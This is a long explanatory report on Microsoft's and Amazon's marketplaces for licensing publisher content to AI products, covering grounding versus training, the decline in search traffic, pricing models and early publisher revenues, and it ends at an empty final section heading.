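# Microsoft, Amazon and the Marketplaces for Licensing Publisher Content to AI

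## What AI companies take from publishers, and how they can pay for it

Microsoft announced the Publisher Content Marketplace (PCM) on February 3, 2026. Publishers offer their articles there, companies that build AI products license them, and publishers earn money based on use, according to Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026). Six days later, the technology news site The Information (2026) reported that Amazon had told publishing executives it was planning a marketplace too.

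### One article, two uses

If a regional newspaper publishes an investigation into why the city closed a bridge, an AI company can use that article at two quite different moments.

One use is training, which happens while the company is building a model. A program collects the article along with an enormous number of other pages, and the company feeds the text through the model, which predicts each next fragment of a word from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve similar predictions. After training, the model no longer uses the article itself. Some trace of it may survive in the numbers, mixed with traces of everything else, and it is very hard to work out what that one article contributed. The company needed only one copy, which it made before any customer had asked a question.

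AI companies also use publishers' articles after training, when somebody asks a chatbot a question such as why a bridge is shut. If the bridge closed in June and the model's training ended in the spring, the model has no information about the closure. The product therefore runs a search, fetches a newspaper's article, and puts the relevant passages into the model's input next to the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, often with a link. This process is called grounding, and the product repeats it, fetching the article again, when another driver asks about detours. Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above its search results, also use grounding. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) groups them with systems that retrieve documents, rather than with chatbots that answer only from their training.

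Grounding lets a publisher sell the same article more than once. Each fetch has a date, a page and a requester, so it can be logged and charged for. News also goes stale, so an AI company that wants correct answers has to keep coming back. But if the company stores its own copy of an article, the publisher's server doesn't record later uses, and the publisher has to rely on someone else's log to count them. Training has no comparable unit to count, so a lump sum is the obvious way to pay for it.

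Deals seem to be moving the same way. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, a media commentator who keeps a log of 99 AI licensing deals, found that the vast majority of those announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. The real shift may be smaller than it appears, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it.

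### Crawlers, robots.txt and the older exchange

Both uses usually start with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and copies them. The data company 51Degrees attributes 13 percent of all web traffic to AI bots and counted over 60 percent more visits from them than a year before (Benjamin, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, September 2026). Publishers call it scraping when a crawler takes their pages without permission or payment.

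A publisher that objects to being crawled can list the unwelcome crawlers in robots.txt, a small text file on its site. Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed the format in 1994, and three in four of the world's top sites now publish one, according to *75% of the web uses robots.txt* by Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools. The file is only a request, so an operator can ignore it and still get the page unless the site also runs software that recognizes and blocks the crawler.

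A publisher may face an awkward choice even when a crawler obeys robots.txt. Since 2023, a site has been able to keep its articles out of the training of Google's Gemini models by adding one line to the file, without affecting its place in Google Search. But Google builds AI Overviews from its search index, so until 2026 a site could stay out of them only by giving up search traffic. On August 31, 2026, after the UK's competition authority intervened, Google gave all websites access to a setting that removes a site from the overviews without penalizing it in ordinary search.

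Hardly any sites left Google's AI Overviews. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, looked at 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers and found that a week later the overviews still cited more than 99.5 percent of them. Liu thinks this is probably because training gives a site little or nothing in return, while a citation brings visibility and some clicks, and a site that withdraws loses its place to a competitor. But blocking is only a rough guide to what owners want, because nearly two thirds of the sites in the study that block Google's training crawler do so through a one-click list from Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites. Some of those owners may never have thought about AI Overviews.

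The US doctrine of fair use permits some copying of copyrighted work without a license. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. An AI company owes nothing for a fair use, so the price of a license depends partly on how both sides expect a court to rule.

Publishers tolerated search crawlers for decades because the crawlers brought them readers. A search engine copied a page into its index, showed a headline and a line or two, and sent anyone who clicked to the publisher, which earned money from advertisements or subscriptions. Microsoft's announcement calls this an "implicit value exchange", and there is decent evidence that publishers benefited. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews research that found Spanish publishers lost traffic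 when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But a news aggregator mostly sends people to the article, whereas a generated answer can give them what they wanted before they click.

### How much search traffic publishers have lost

Many of the public figures come from one firm, Chartbeat, whose analytics software runs on thousands of news and media sites. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported on Chartbeat's newest annual comparison, which covers hundreds of publishers. Their referrals from Google Search fell 40 percent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a drop as the year before. Chartbeat had earlier given the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism data on more than 2,500 news sites, where these referrals fell 33 percent from November 2024 to November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers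 expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The two figures can't be combined into a single trend because the periods overlap and the groups of sites differ.

Small publishers have lost a much larger share of their search traffic than large ones. Over two years, search referrals fell 60 percent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily pageviews, 47 percent at medium-sized sites and 22 percent at sites with more than 100,000, according to Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The change in search's share of pageviews also varied by region. In North America, it fell from 21 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 12 percent a year later, according to Rijo's *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (2026). In Africa, it rose from 41 to 46 percent, the only increase among the ten regions compared.

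Google Discover, a feed that suggests articles to people who haven't searched for anything, has hidden losses in publishers' other traffic from Google. In Chartbeat's 2025 data on 565 US and UK news publishers, search made up 19 percent of traffic, about the same as in 2019. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* pointed out that this figure included Discover, which had become the main source of Google referrals.

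Total readership has fallen far less than search traffic. Average weekly pageviews across the network fell from about 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, a 6 percent decline that Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* describes as normal variation after a big election year. More pageviews now come from people moving between pages of the same site, or arriving from emails, apps and messages. Chatbots have not made up for the lost search traffic. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still accounted for under 1 percent of pageviews.

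The best evidence on how much of the search loss comes from AI answers is an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and closed the gap they left on the page; another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, against 0.61 for people who couldn't. That is 38 percent fewer clicks, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent in ProMarket. The groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is good reason to think the overview itself caused the difference. Hiding it did not make people less satisfied with their searches.

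Wikipedia seems to have lost much less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet made overviews standard. Search traffic to the English versions fell about 5 percent relative to the others between May and December 2024. The effect on a search that displayed an overview was presumably larger, because only around 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed overviews on only some searches at the time.

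These figures allow a rough check on the 40 percent decline. The analytics company Similarweb, whose data Liu cites, found overviews on 15 percent of US searches in mid-2025 and 43 percent in mid-2026. If each overview removes 40 percent of the clicks a search would otherwise produce, total clicks would fall by about 12 percent over that year. Even if each overview removed every click, the fall would be about 33 percent. This estimate assumes that searches leading to news sites are typical of all searches, which they may not be, and it compares US searches with a wider group of publishers. Still, overviews probably account for only part of the loss. Other possible causes include people asking a chatbot instead of searching, and Google's changes to its ranking system. In January, TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) called AI's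 exact share of the decline uncertain, and it still is, though less so since the experiment.

### The forms of payment

If letting AI companies copy its content no longer brings a publisher readers, it can ask for money instead. The simplest contract is a flat-fee deal, in which the buyer pays a fixed sum for a set period, however much it uses the content. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024 for $250 million, or about $50 million a year.

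A usage-based fee rises with how often the buyer uses the content or how valuable that use is. The usual unit, borrowed from advertising, is the CPM, or price per thousand uses. At a CPM of $10, 50,000 uses cost $500. In a revenue share, the publisher receives a percentage of money that somebody else collects. One deal can combine usage-based fees and revenue shares. Digiday's *Turning scraped content into paid assets* reports, citing a person familiar with the arrangement, that Yahoo pays for content in Microsoft's marketplace on a CPM basis and publishers get a share of that payment. A blanket license covers everything in a collection for a single fee. The body that sells the license later divides the fee among the owners, much as music-rights societies divide the fees they collect from radio stations.

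The choice between a fixed and a variable fee mostly determines who carries the risk. Suppose an invented publisher, the Harbor Gazette, expects an AI builder (any company or developer that makes an AI product and might buy content for it) to use its articles 10 million times next year. It could accept a flat $100,000, a CPM of $10 (that is, $10 per thousand uses), or $60,000 plus a CPM of $4. At the expected level of use, all three options pay $100,000.

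| Uses in the year | Flat fee | CPM of $10 | $60,000 plus CPM of $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million (half) | $100,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| 10 million (as expected) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 million (double) | $100,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |

Under the flat fee, the Gazette knows its income and can use it to hire a reporter. But if use doubles, it has in effect sold its work at $5 per thousand, and if use halves, the buyer has overpaid. Under the CPM, the Gazette earns more when use rises and bears the whole loss when use falls, while its reporters' salaries stay the same. Under the mixture, its income also rises and falls with use, but only 40 percent as much.

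The Gazette also has little control over which year it gets. The AI builder's software selects which sources to fetch, and a per-use fee gives the builder a reason to fetch fewer paid ones, while a flat fee adds no charge for another fetch. The builder may instead use a cheaper newspaper or scrape the same article for free. A publishing executive told Digiday that AI companies have so far been able to take what they want from the open web, so a marketplace has to show buyers that licensed content is easier to get and makes their products better.

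## How Microsoft's marketplace works

### From the Monaco summit to the announcement

Microsoft was the only buyer lined up for its marketplace when it pitched the idea to publishers. In September 2025, it invited publishing executives to a summit in Monaco and showed them a slide that read "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP" (intellectual property). Axios broke the story. Neowin's *Microsoft is reportedly building an AI marketplace to pay publishers for content* said that Microsoft was discussing a pilot with a few US publishers and had given no launch date. Microsoft would first buy content for its own AI assistant, Copilot. It planned to add more publishers and other AI products while it worked out its tools, policies and prices, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft to Compensate Publishers for Content Used by AI*.

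According to The Decoder's *Microsoft reportedly plans AI content marketplace for select publishers*, most large AI companies that licensed content at the time paid flat fees. Microsoft already had Copilot partnerships with the news agency Reuters and the German publisher Axel Springer. While it was offering to pay some publishers for future use of their work, it was also defending itself, alongside OpenAI, against a copyright suit from *The New York Times* over alleged past copying.

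Three publishers confirmed agreements that autumn. Gannett, which owns *USA Today* and more than 200 local newspapers, announced its deal in late October with its quarterly results, PPC Land reported. The company, which soon afterwards renamed itself USA Today Co., had timed the agreement to support the marketplace's launch, according to the transcript in AllMind's *TDAY Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

People Inc., the publisher of *People* and *InStyle*, followed on November 4. According to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told shareholders that Microsoft would pay "a la carte", whereas OpenAI pays the company a lump sum for "all you can eat". Vogel was happy with either arrangement, as long as the AI company respected the content and paid for it.

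People Inc. had good reason to look for new income, because Google Search supplied 24 percent of its traffic, down from 60 percent in 2021. People Inc. also blocks most AI crawlers to push AI companies toward paid licenses, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that sells its reporting to other news organizations, signed at about the same time. Kristin Heitmann, its chief revenue officer, called the marketplace experimental in Digiday's *Media Briefing* but said AP wanted "a seat at that table". She wanted to be able to object when necessary, both for AP and for its customers. People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, Jon Roberts, talked about helping to build the marketplace "from the ground floor". Both companies were joining partly to influence the rules while Microsoft was still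 writing them. They didn't have to give up much to join. People Inc. kept its OpenAI deal, and AP already had agreements with OpenAI and Google.

Microsoft had its own reasons to recruit publishers. Brian Wieser, who runs the advisory firm Madison and Wall, told Digiday that Microsoft saw an opportunity to become the dominant software company again, and that AI products increasingly depend on good content. Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, welcomed the marketplace mainly as an acknowledgment that publishers deserve payment.

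In its February 2026 announcement, Microsoft said publishers had helped it design the marketplace, shaping its early decisions on licensing, pricing, governance, analytics and the process for joining. It named seven of them: The Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc., USA Today Co. and Vox Media. All seven are large American companies, and none is a book publisher, as Publishers Weekly noted.

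Microsoft described the marketplace as a pilot ready for more participants, though some outlets called it a launch. Publishers that wanted to join could fill in an interest form, linked from Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026), but they could not simply open an account and start selling.

### How an article passes through the marketplace

Suppose the Harbor Gazette joins and wants to sell its investigation into the closed bridge. Much of the public information about what happens next comes from Digiday's interview with Nikhil Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, titled *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*.

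The Gazette first has to work out what it owns. Its own reporters wrote the text, but the photograph of the cracked girder may have come from a picture agency under a license that covers only the Gazette's pages. In that case, the Gazette can't license the photograph to an AI company. Kolar said the pilot's first phase included a way for publishers to clean up such material, so that only content available for licensing goes through. He didn't explain who checks the material or whether software helps.

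Articles from news agencies raise the same problem. If the Gazette printed an AP report about the bridge, AP would presumably want to license that report itself. If the marketplace also accepted the report from the Gazette, it could pay the wrong company or charge an AI builder twice for the same text. AP therefore has a direct interest in how the marketplace handles rights, apart from what it hopes to earn.

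The Gazette then sets its terms. Publishers have to set minimum prices, according to Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*. According to Digiday's interview, Microsoft and the pilot publishers also discussed which usage rights publishers would be comfortable granting, which settings they would want to control, and which existing restrictions on their content they would need to declare. Microsoft hasn't published the list of options, so it's unclear whether the Gazette could, for example, let a consumer chatbot summarize its investigation but refuse to license it to a company building a rival local news app.

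Next, the content goes into Microsoft's system. This matters most for articles that an ordinary crawler can't easily reach. Microsoft said in its announcement that much authoritative material is behind paywalls or in specialized archives. If the bridge investigation is for subscribers only, the Gazette can supply the full text to paying AI builders without opening it to everyone else. AI builders have a reason to pay if they could otherwise see only the opening paragraph.

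AI builders browse the available content and license it for what Microsoft calls "specific grounding scenarios". Roth (2026), in *Microsoft says it's building an app store for AI content licensing*, described a hub that displays publishers' terms so that AI companies can compare them and arrange deals. The maker of a driving assistant, for instance, might license local newspapers to answer questions about road closures. In the pilot, the buyer was Copilot, in both its business and consumer versions.

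When someone asks about the bridge and the assistant bases its answer on the Gazette's article, the system should record the use, report it to the paper and pay for it. Microsoft promises reports that show publishers how buyers have valued their content and where it could be worth more. Kolar said publishers had asked for this because they wanted to know what to do differently. If the Gazette learned that assistants used its transport stories in thousands of answers and its restaurant reviews in almost none, it might hire another transport reporter. It might also neglect subjects that its readers care about but chatbot users rarely ask about.

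Microsoft ran the marketplace, kept the records and, through Copilot, was the first buyer. Tim Frank, its corporate vice president for AI monetization, told Axios (*Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet*, 2026) that the company has no conflicting interests as a platform because its business is to help its customers succeed. That argument is fairly persuasive when another company is the buyer and Microsoft only provides the service, but less so when Copilot is the buyer, since every payment to a publisher is then a cost to Microsoft. An outside audit of the records would help, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention one.

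### What worked in the pilot and what was planned

Kolar gave his interview in early February 2026, and he was fairly open about which parts were unfinished.

| Part of the design | State in early February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taking in content and sorting out rights | Working in the pilot |
| Copilot as a buyer | Working in the pilot |
| Reports to publishers on use | Working in the pilot |
| Contracts | A separate negotiation with each publisher |
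| Standard "click-to-sign" contract | Under discussion, not final |
| "Bring your own license" | In development |
| Buyers outside Microsoft | Yahoo joining, others planned |
| Access for builders that don't use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Planned |
| Payment for "demonstrated value" | A starting principle, with several pricing models under test |

The working parts of Microsoft's marketplace were mostly technical. It could take in content, supply it to Copilot and report how Copilot used it. The commercial features that would let thousands of publishers and AI builders trade without a long negotiation each time were mostly still planned.

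### The click-to-sign contract

Microsoft's case for a marketplace rests largely on the difficulty of negotiating individual deals. Kolar said that AI companies and publishers had been spending months on them, with little trust on either side. If 100 publishers each traded directly with 20 AI builders, they would need 2,000 contracts. If each of them signed once with a marketplace, they would need 120. But that would still be a lot of work if every publisher spent three months on its contract, which Kolar said he wanted to avoid.

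His answer was a common contract that most publishers could accept with a click. Microsoft had done something similar at MSN, its news portal, which carries other publishers' stories. It used to negotiate every MSN contract separately, then switched to click-to-sign, and according to Kolar the portal now has 18,000 brands. He said Microsoft was taking the same approach with PCM.

MSN is decent evidence that Microsoft can sign up a very large number of publishers, but weaker evidence that one contract can suit them all here. On MSN, a publisher knows who will use its work and roughly where it will appear, whereas a PCM contract has to cover products from companies that may not have joined yet, including some that compete with the publisher. A standard contract also works only if publishers accept its limits. If the Gazette can change only the settings Microsoft provides, it can sign in minutes,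 but anything unusual it wants would require a new setting or a separate negotiation.

Kolar expected that European contracts might need slightly different terms, and Microsoft had begun asking European publishers to help design them. It had also approached the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising.

Microsoft does not seem to have announced a finished standard contract since. Its *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026), a June post aimed at marketers, called for new economic models that would benefit publishers, among others, but mentioned neither PCM nor a contract. Microsoft has released a related feature in Clarity, its web analytics tool, that shows any user when AI systems cite their pages and which queries the systems used to find them. This is similar to the reporting PCM promises its publishers, but Clarity users are not paid.

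Microsoft was also still making separate deals. In July 2026, it agreed to pay the Australian media company Nine Entertainment an undisclosed sum so that Copilot could show headlines, snippets and summaries from Nine's newspapers (AdNews, *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft*, 2026). The article doesn't mention PCM. The separate deal is only weak evidence that the standard contract had stalled, because Nine is outside the United States, where the pilot began, and a large publisher might prefer to negotiate even if a standard contract existed. Microsoft could also have finished the contract and shown it only to publishers that applied.

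### Bringing a license from elsewhere

Some of the larger pilot publishers had already sold licenses to AI companies, so a marketplace that handled only new sales would have excluded part of their business. Kolar proposed "bring your own license", which would let a publisher and an AI builder agree on a price elsewhere and use PCM to deliver the content.

People Inc. and OpenAI, for example, could keep their lump-sum agreement and, if both wanted, send the articles through Microsoft's system. People Inc. might then get one set of reports covering several buyers' use of its content. An AI builder with twenty separate licenses could connect to one system instead of twenty. Microsoft would have more content moving through its marketplace, even though it had no part in setting the price.

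This feature might also make PCM less of a marketplace. If the biggest publishers negotiated privately and used Microsoft mainly for delivery, smaller ones would learn little from the marketplace about what their own work might sell for. The Gazette would see that People Inc.'s articles were available, but not what OpenAI had paid for them. Kolar presented the feature as an additional benefit for publishers, and it may be one, but it is most useful to those that can already get a deal.

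Kolar told Digiday that PCM was for anyone, including AI builders that don't use Azure, and that Microsoft wanted both small developers and the largest AI companies as buyers. This is probably the most important of the plans for publishers, because if only Microsoft's products buy, a publisher has little more than a usage-based contract with Microsoft. In April 2026, Axios reported that Microsoft was still in talks with other AI companies about joining.

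Microsoft's idea of a publisher is broad too. Kolar wanted content from any source, not just newspapers and magazines. Axios listed map data, product catalogs and health information as other things the marketplace might sell. An AI builder might find it convenient to get all of these in one place, but the Gazette would be competing for the same budget with companies that sell maps. Map data may be more useful than the Gazette's investigation for answering a driver's question about a detour.

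### Payment for "demonstrated value"

Microsoft wrote in its announcement that it would pay publishers on "delivered value", which Kolar called "demonstrated value". For example, he said an AI builder won't pay much when a user just wants to know the score of a game, but may be willing to pay a lot more when a user is making an important decision and needs a source that nothing else can replace.

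The sports score is also a weak product for legal reasons. US copyright protects the way a reporter describes a game but not the fact that it ended 3–1, so an AI company can repeat the score without buying a license. Microsoft seems to want a similar boundary in its marketplace. Axios reported that the company was working on standards to help publishers and AI platforms agree on what information is free to use, such as the time of sunset. Axios called this "fair use information", but sunset times are free because copyright doesn't cover facts, not because of fair use. Publishers would earn money from material that isn't free to use, such as original reporting, product tests and expert advice.

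Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, which manages advertising for online publishers, gave Digiday a more exact definition, in which payment depends on how much a piece of content contributed to an answer and how valuable the question was to the AI company. An article that supplied most of an answer about investments would therefore earn more than an article that supplied as much of one about the most popular Pokémon. Bannister thought this was by far the best way to pay publishers, and also the most complicated.

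The value of content also changes with time. An anonymous publishing executive told Digiday about a package of articles that the executive's company publishes every spring. The executive thought AI companies would pay well for it in the first 24 hours but probably not afterwards. A single yearly price would be too low on the first day and too high for most of the year.

An accurate price can be hard to predict. If every use has its own price, the developer of a small AI product can't know what next month will cost, and may decide that the open web is good enough. Kolar acknowledged that buyers need some consistency and said the pricing was "currently extremely complex, so some simplicity has to come in". The CPM that Yahoo reportedly pays is much easier to budget for, but if Yahoo pays the same CPM for everything, a publisher earns as much for a sports score as for an investigation.

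Microsoft has some evidence that the content is worth paying for. It wrote that Copilot's answers improved meaningfully in its own tests when the assistant had premium content. Kolar added that users' sessions were successful more often and that clicks and citations increased. Neither gave any figures or described how Microsoft ran the tests. The results are plausible, since a model can't easily give a good answer from an article it hasn't seen, but Microsoft also has an interest in promoting the marketplace.

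An AI builder couldn't work out what to pay the Gazette from even a large improvement, because Kolar was comparing Copilot with and without premium content as a whole. A builder that already licenses three newspapers in the same city needs to know how much a fourth would improve its answers, which may be very little. If the Gazette is the only newspaper that investigated the bridge, it may greatly improve answers on that subject and barely affect the rest. Microsoft hasn't said how it would separate one publisher's contribution from another's. Kolar said only that Microsoft would keep running experiments, and warned that it might not end up with the pricing model it launched with.

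It was also unclear who would have the final word. A publisher can set a minimum price but can't make an AI builder pay it, and it depends on others for data on what its work was worth. Digiday also raised the concern that if citations count as evidence of value, most of the money could go to big brands that AI products already cite often.

### Grounding or training

The news coverage could have led many readers to think that Microsoft was building a market for training data. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft to Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Companies*, wrote that publishers would sell their content "for use in chatbot training". After the February announcement, Windows Central wrote in *The AI web should respect quality content* that AI builders would license content to better train their products. Gülen (2026) correctly described grounding in the text of the article,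 but its headline was *Microsoft unveils AI licensing hub to pay publishers for model training*. Others, including Search Engine Land and Roth, described the use as grounding throughout.

Microsoft wrote that AI builders license content for grounding, and its announcement doesn't mention training. The design also fits grounding much better, because payments and reports both depend on counting uses, which isn't possible with training.

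The mistake could affect whether a publisher joins. One that refuses to sell training rights might stay away for no reason. Another might assume that joining settles whether AI builders may train on its articles, when a license for grounding leaves that open. The Gazette would still need to know whether an AI builder may keep the text it receives and train a model on it later. The executive who spoke to Digiday listed several ways a buyer might want to use an article: once, for a set period, in an index forever, or to train a model. In principle, each should have its own price. The pilot contracts may well deal with this, but they are not public.

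### What Microsoft left undisclosed

The biggest gap in the February announcement is the prices. Microsoft didn't publish a rate, a range or an example, so a publisher outside the pilot couldn't estimate what it would earn. If AI builders used the Gazette's articles 10 million times in a year, the paper would receive $10,000 at a CPM of $1 and $200,000 at a CPM of $20. The smaller sum might not cover the cost of sorting out the rights to its archive, while the larger one could pay for several reporters.

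Microsoft didn't say in February what it would keep for itself, either. In April, Frank told Axios that Microsoft would charge a low technology fee for access to its services and take no cut of transactions. He gave no rate, and Axios didn't report whether publishers, AI builders or both would pay. A fixed fee of $5,000 a year would matter little to People Inc. but would take half of the Gazette's $10,000. A fee on each use would be fairer to small publishers but hard to distinguish from the cut that Frank ruled out.

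It is also unclear who can join. Microsoft said the marketplace would support publishers of all sizes, including independent ones, and that it was looking for "values-aligned partners". It didn't explain what would disqualify a publisher or an AI builder, or how it would decide whether content counts as premium.

Microsoft also did not explain how PCM would fit with other licensing systems. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is an open standard, backed by publishers, that lets a website state how the operators of AI crawlers should pay for its content. Roth reported that when The Verge asked whether RSL would work with PCM, Microsoft spokesperson Courtney Ramirez had nothing specific to share. If the two systems don't connect, a publisher that uses both would have to enter its terms twice and keep them consistent. Otherwise, an AI builder that found different prices on the Gazette's website and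 in Microsoft's marketplace would presumably choose the lower one.

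## Buyers, sellers and money in Microsoft's marketplace since launch

Microsoft's marketplace still seemed small in December 2026. It had about eight publishers and one outside buyer that Microsoft had named, and nobody had disclosed how much money passed through it. The best evidence of the amount comes from the quarterly results of two members, USA Today Co. and People Inc., but both report their income from Microsoft together with income from other partners.

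### Yahoo as seller and buyer

Yahoo offers its own content in the marketplace and can also license other publishers' content there. It wants that content for Scout, an AI search engine and chatbot it launched in January 2026. Scout draws on material from Yahoo and other publishers, and its answers include citations and links, according to Digiday.

Yahoo built Scout with Microsoft's grounding API, which other companies' software can call to get material for an answer. If a Scout user asks about the closed bridge, Microsoft's service might therefore affect whether the answer uses the Harbor Gazette or another newspaper. Neither company has explained how much of the selection Microsoft handles.

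Digiday's anonymous source gave no figure for Yahoo's CPM or for the share of it that publishers receive. As a hypothetical example, if Scout used marketplace articles 2 million times at $10 per thousand uses, Yahoo would pay $20,000. A 70 percent share would give publishers $14,000 in total, and a newspaper that supplied 5 percent of the uses would receive $700 of that. The remaining $6,000 would presumably go to Microsoft.

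This is hard to reconcile with Tim Frank's statement two months later, in April, that Microsoft would take no cut of transactions. If so, publishers should receive the whole $20,000, less any technology fee they owe. Microsoft may have changed its terms, or the source may only have meant that publishers divide Yahoo's payment among themselves.

Yahoo's CPM may also vary with the content. Jon Roberts of People Inc. said that Microsoft's marketplace won't use flat pricing because flat rates would encourage clickbait, according to Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom*.

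Yahoo's participation is weak evidence that other AI builders will pay. Yahoo already used Microsoft's technology, so joining was probably easy, and it can earn money from the marketplace as well as spend it there. It also owns a lot of content that Scout can use for free. A startup with no content of its own would need better answers to justify the whole cost. Yahoo later took a collective license too, so it isn't relying on Microsoft's marketplace alone.

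### Few new members

At an advertising conference in Las Vegas, Roberts said Microsoft's list of publishers had grown to eight, according to AdExchanger's *Microsoft To Publishers* (2026). Microsoft had named seven in February and said there were others, so the list may not have grown at all. Roberts might also have been counting Yahoo among the eight. He said Microsoft's goal was to sign up the entire open web.

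A likely reason for the slow growth is the unfinished standard contract, since without it every new member needs its own negotiation. Microsoft also had little to offer thousands of new sellers while it had so few buyers. A lack of contact with publishers doesn't explain the slow growth. Nikhil Kolar of Microsoft said at the same conference that his team had held some 430 meetings with publishers the year before, 50 of which he attended.

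AdExchanger reported that Microsoft had opened the marketplace to other AI companies, but didn't name any. Yahoo seems to be the only outside buyer Microsoft has identified. Microsoft also doesn't seem to have announced a European publisher, although Kolar said in February that talks in Europe had begun.

### The agreement with Nine

In July 2026, Microsoft reached a deal in Australia with Nine Entertainment that covers *The Australian Financial Review*, *The Sydney Morning Herald*, *The Age*, *Brisbane Times* and *WAtoday*. Copilot sends users to those titles for the full story. Tobitt (2026), in *News generative AI deals revealed*, described the deal as Microsoft's first for news content in the Asia Pacific region.

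Nine's deal with Microsoft is probably separate from the marketplace. USA Today Co., People Inc. and AP all mentioned the marketplace when they confirmed their agreements, but the two Nine executives and one Microsoft executive quoted by AdNews didn't mention it, or any buyer other than Microsoft. Microsoft could still deliver Nine's articles through the marketplace's system, using the "bring your own license" feature that Kolar described, but that wouldn't make them available to other AI builders.

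Nine had already found some smaller buyers, apparently without a marketplace. In February, its chief executive, Matt Stanton, said it had licensed content to two Australian companies for use in their own AI systems. Microsoft hopes to attract this kind of customer too. A small newspaper with no sales team for such deals would have a harder time finding these customers, so it might benefit more than Nine from Microsoft's help.

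### Revenue at USA Today Co. and People Inc.

USA Today Co.'s "digital other" revenue, which includes AI deals, more than doubled to $33.75 million in the first quarter, according to Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1*. Mike Reed, the chief executive, said that agreements such as those with Meta and Microsoft had a "notable impact".

This led PPC Land to run an exaggerated headline, *USA TODAY Co. makes more money from AI than ads* (2026). The article reports $80.9 million in digital advertising revenue for the quarter, more than twice the revenue of the "digital other" category, only part of which comes from AI.

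The category then fell to $20.4 million in the second quarter (PPC Land, *USA TODAY Co. loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter*, 2026). People Inc. reports a different category, licensing, which rose 49 percent in the third quarter (Rijo, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*, 2026).

| Company and quarter of 2026 | What the category includes | Revenue | Increase on a year earlier |
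|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co., first | AI deals, other licensing, syndication, affiliate income | $33.75 million | $18.8 million |
| USA Today Co., second | The same | $20.4 million | About $3.4 million |
| People Inc., third | Apple News, AI companies, other partners | $52.7 million | About $17 million |

The large drop at USA Today Co. suggests that Copilot's use of its articles wasn't the main cause of the first-quarter jump. A $13 million fall in usage payments over three months would be surprising for a product that people use every day. A large one-time or irregular payment seems a more likely cause. Reed told investors that licensing revenue was "a little bit lumpy" in the near term. He contrasted archives, which an AI company needs only once to train a model, with fresh reporting, which he expects to become more valuable.

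The second-quarter figures also put a rough limit on how much Microsoft paid USA Today Co. The publisher had no marketplace income a year earlier, so if everything else in the category stayed the same, Microsoft paid it at most $3.4 million, or 0.6 percent of the publisher's total revenue. It could have paid more if other income in the category fell, and much less if Meta or another AI company accounted for most of the growth.

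Licensing as a whole is worth having. People Inc.'s digital revenue rose by about $5 million in the third quarter, but would have fallen by about $12 million without the growth in licensing. However, its licensing revenue also comes from Apple News, which is a news app, and from multi-year deals with OpenAI and Meta. Other publishers can therefore learn almost nothing from its results about what they might earn from Microsoft.

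Both companies are making cuts despite their licensing deals. People Inc. is eliminating 195 jobs. USA Today Co.'s total revenue fell 7.4 percent in the third quarter, and it started a program to reduce costs by $100 million a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

Roberts, whose company belongs to Microsoft's marketplace, told a publishing conference that there was a boom in companies claiming they could sell publishers' content, but "not yet a boom in the money". He was speaking about marketplaces in general.

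He did think the money could become interesting. Digiday reported his calculation, which started from OpenAI's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, or $25 for premium ones. He then imagined AI systems someday reading a publisher's work ten times as often as people do and paying $15 per thousand reads. If people read the Gazette's articles a million times a year, AI systems would read them 10 million times and the paper would earn $150,000.

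Roberts' numbers would be difficult to achieve with ordinary searches. At $15 per thousand, reading one article per search would cost more than the search itself, for which OpenAI charges $10 per thousand, and a search may retrieve several articles. The maker of a free chatbot probably wouldn't pay that much. An investment adviser might, because the price could work for premium searches or for a product that earns much more from an answer than the search costs.

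### Whether premium content improves answers

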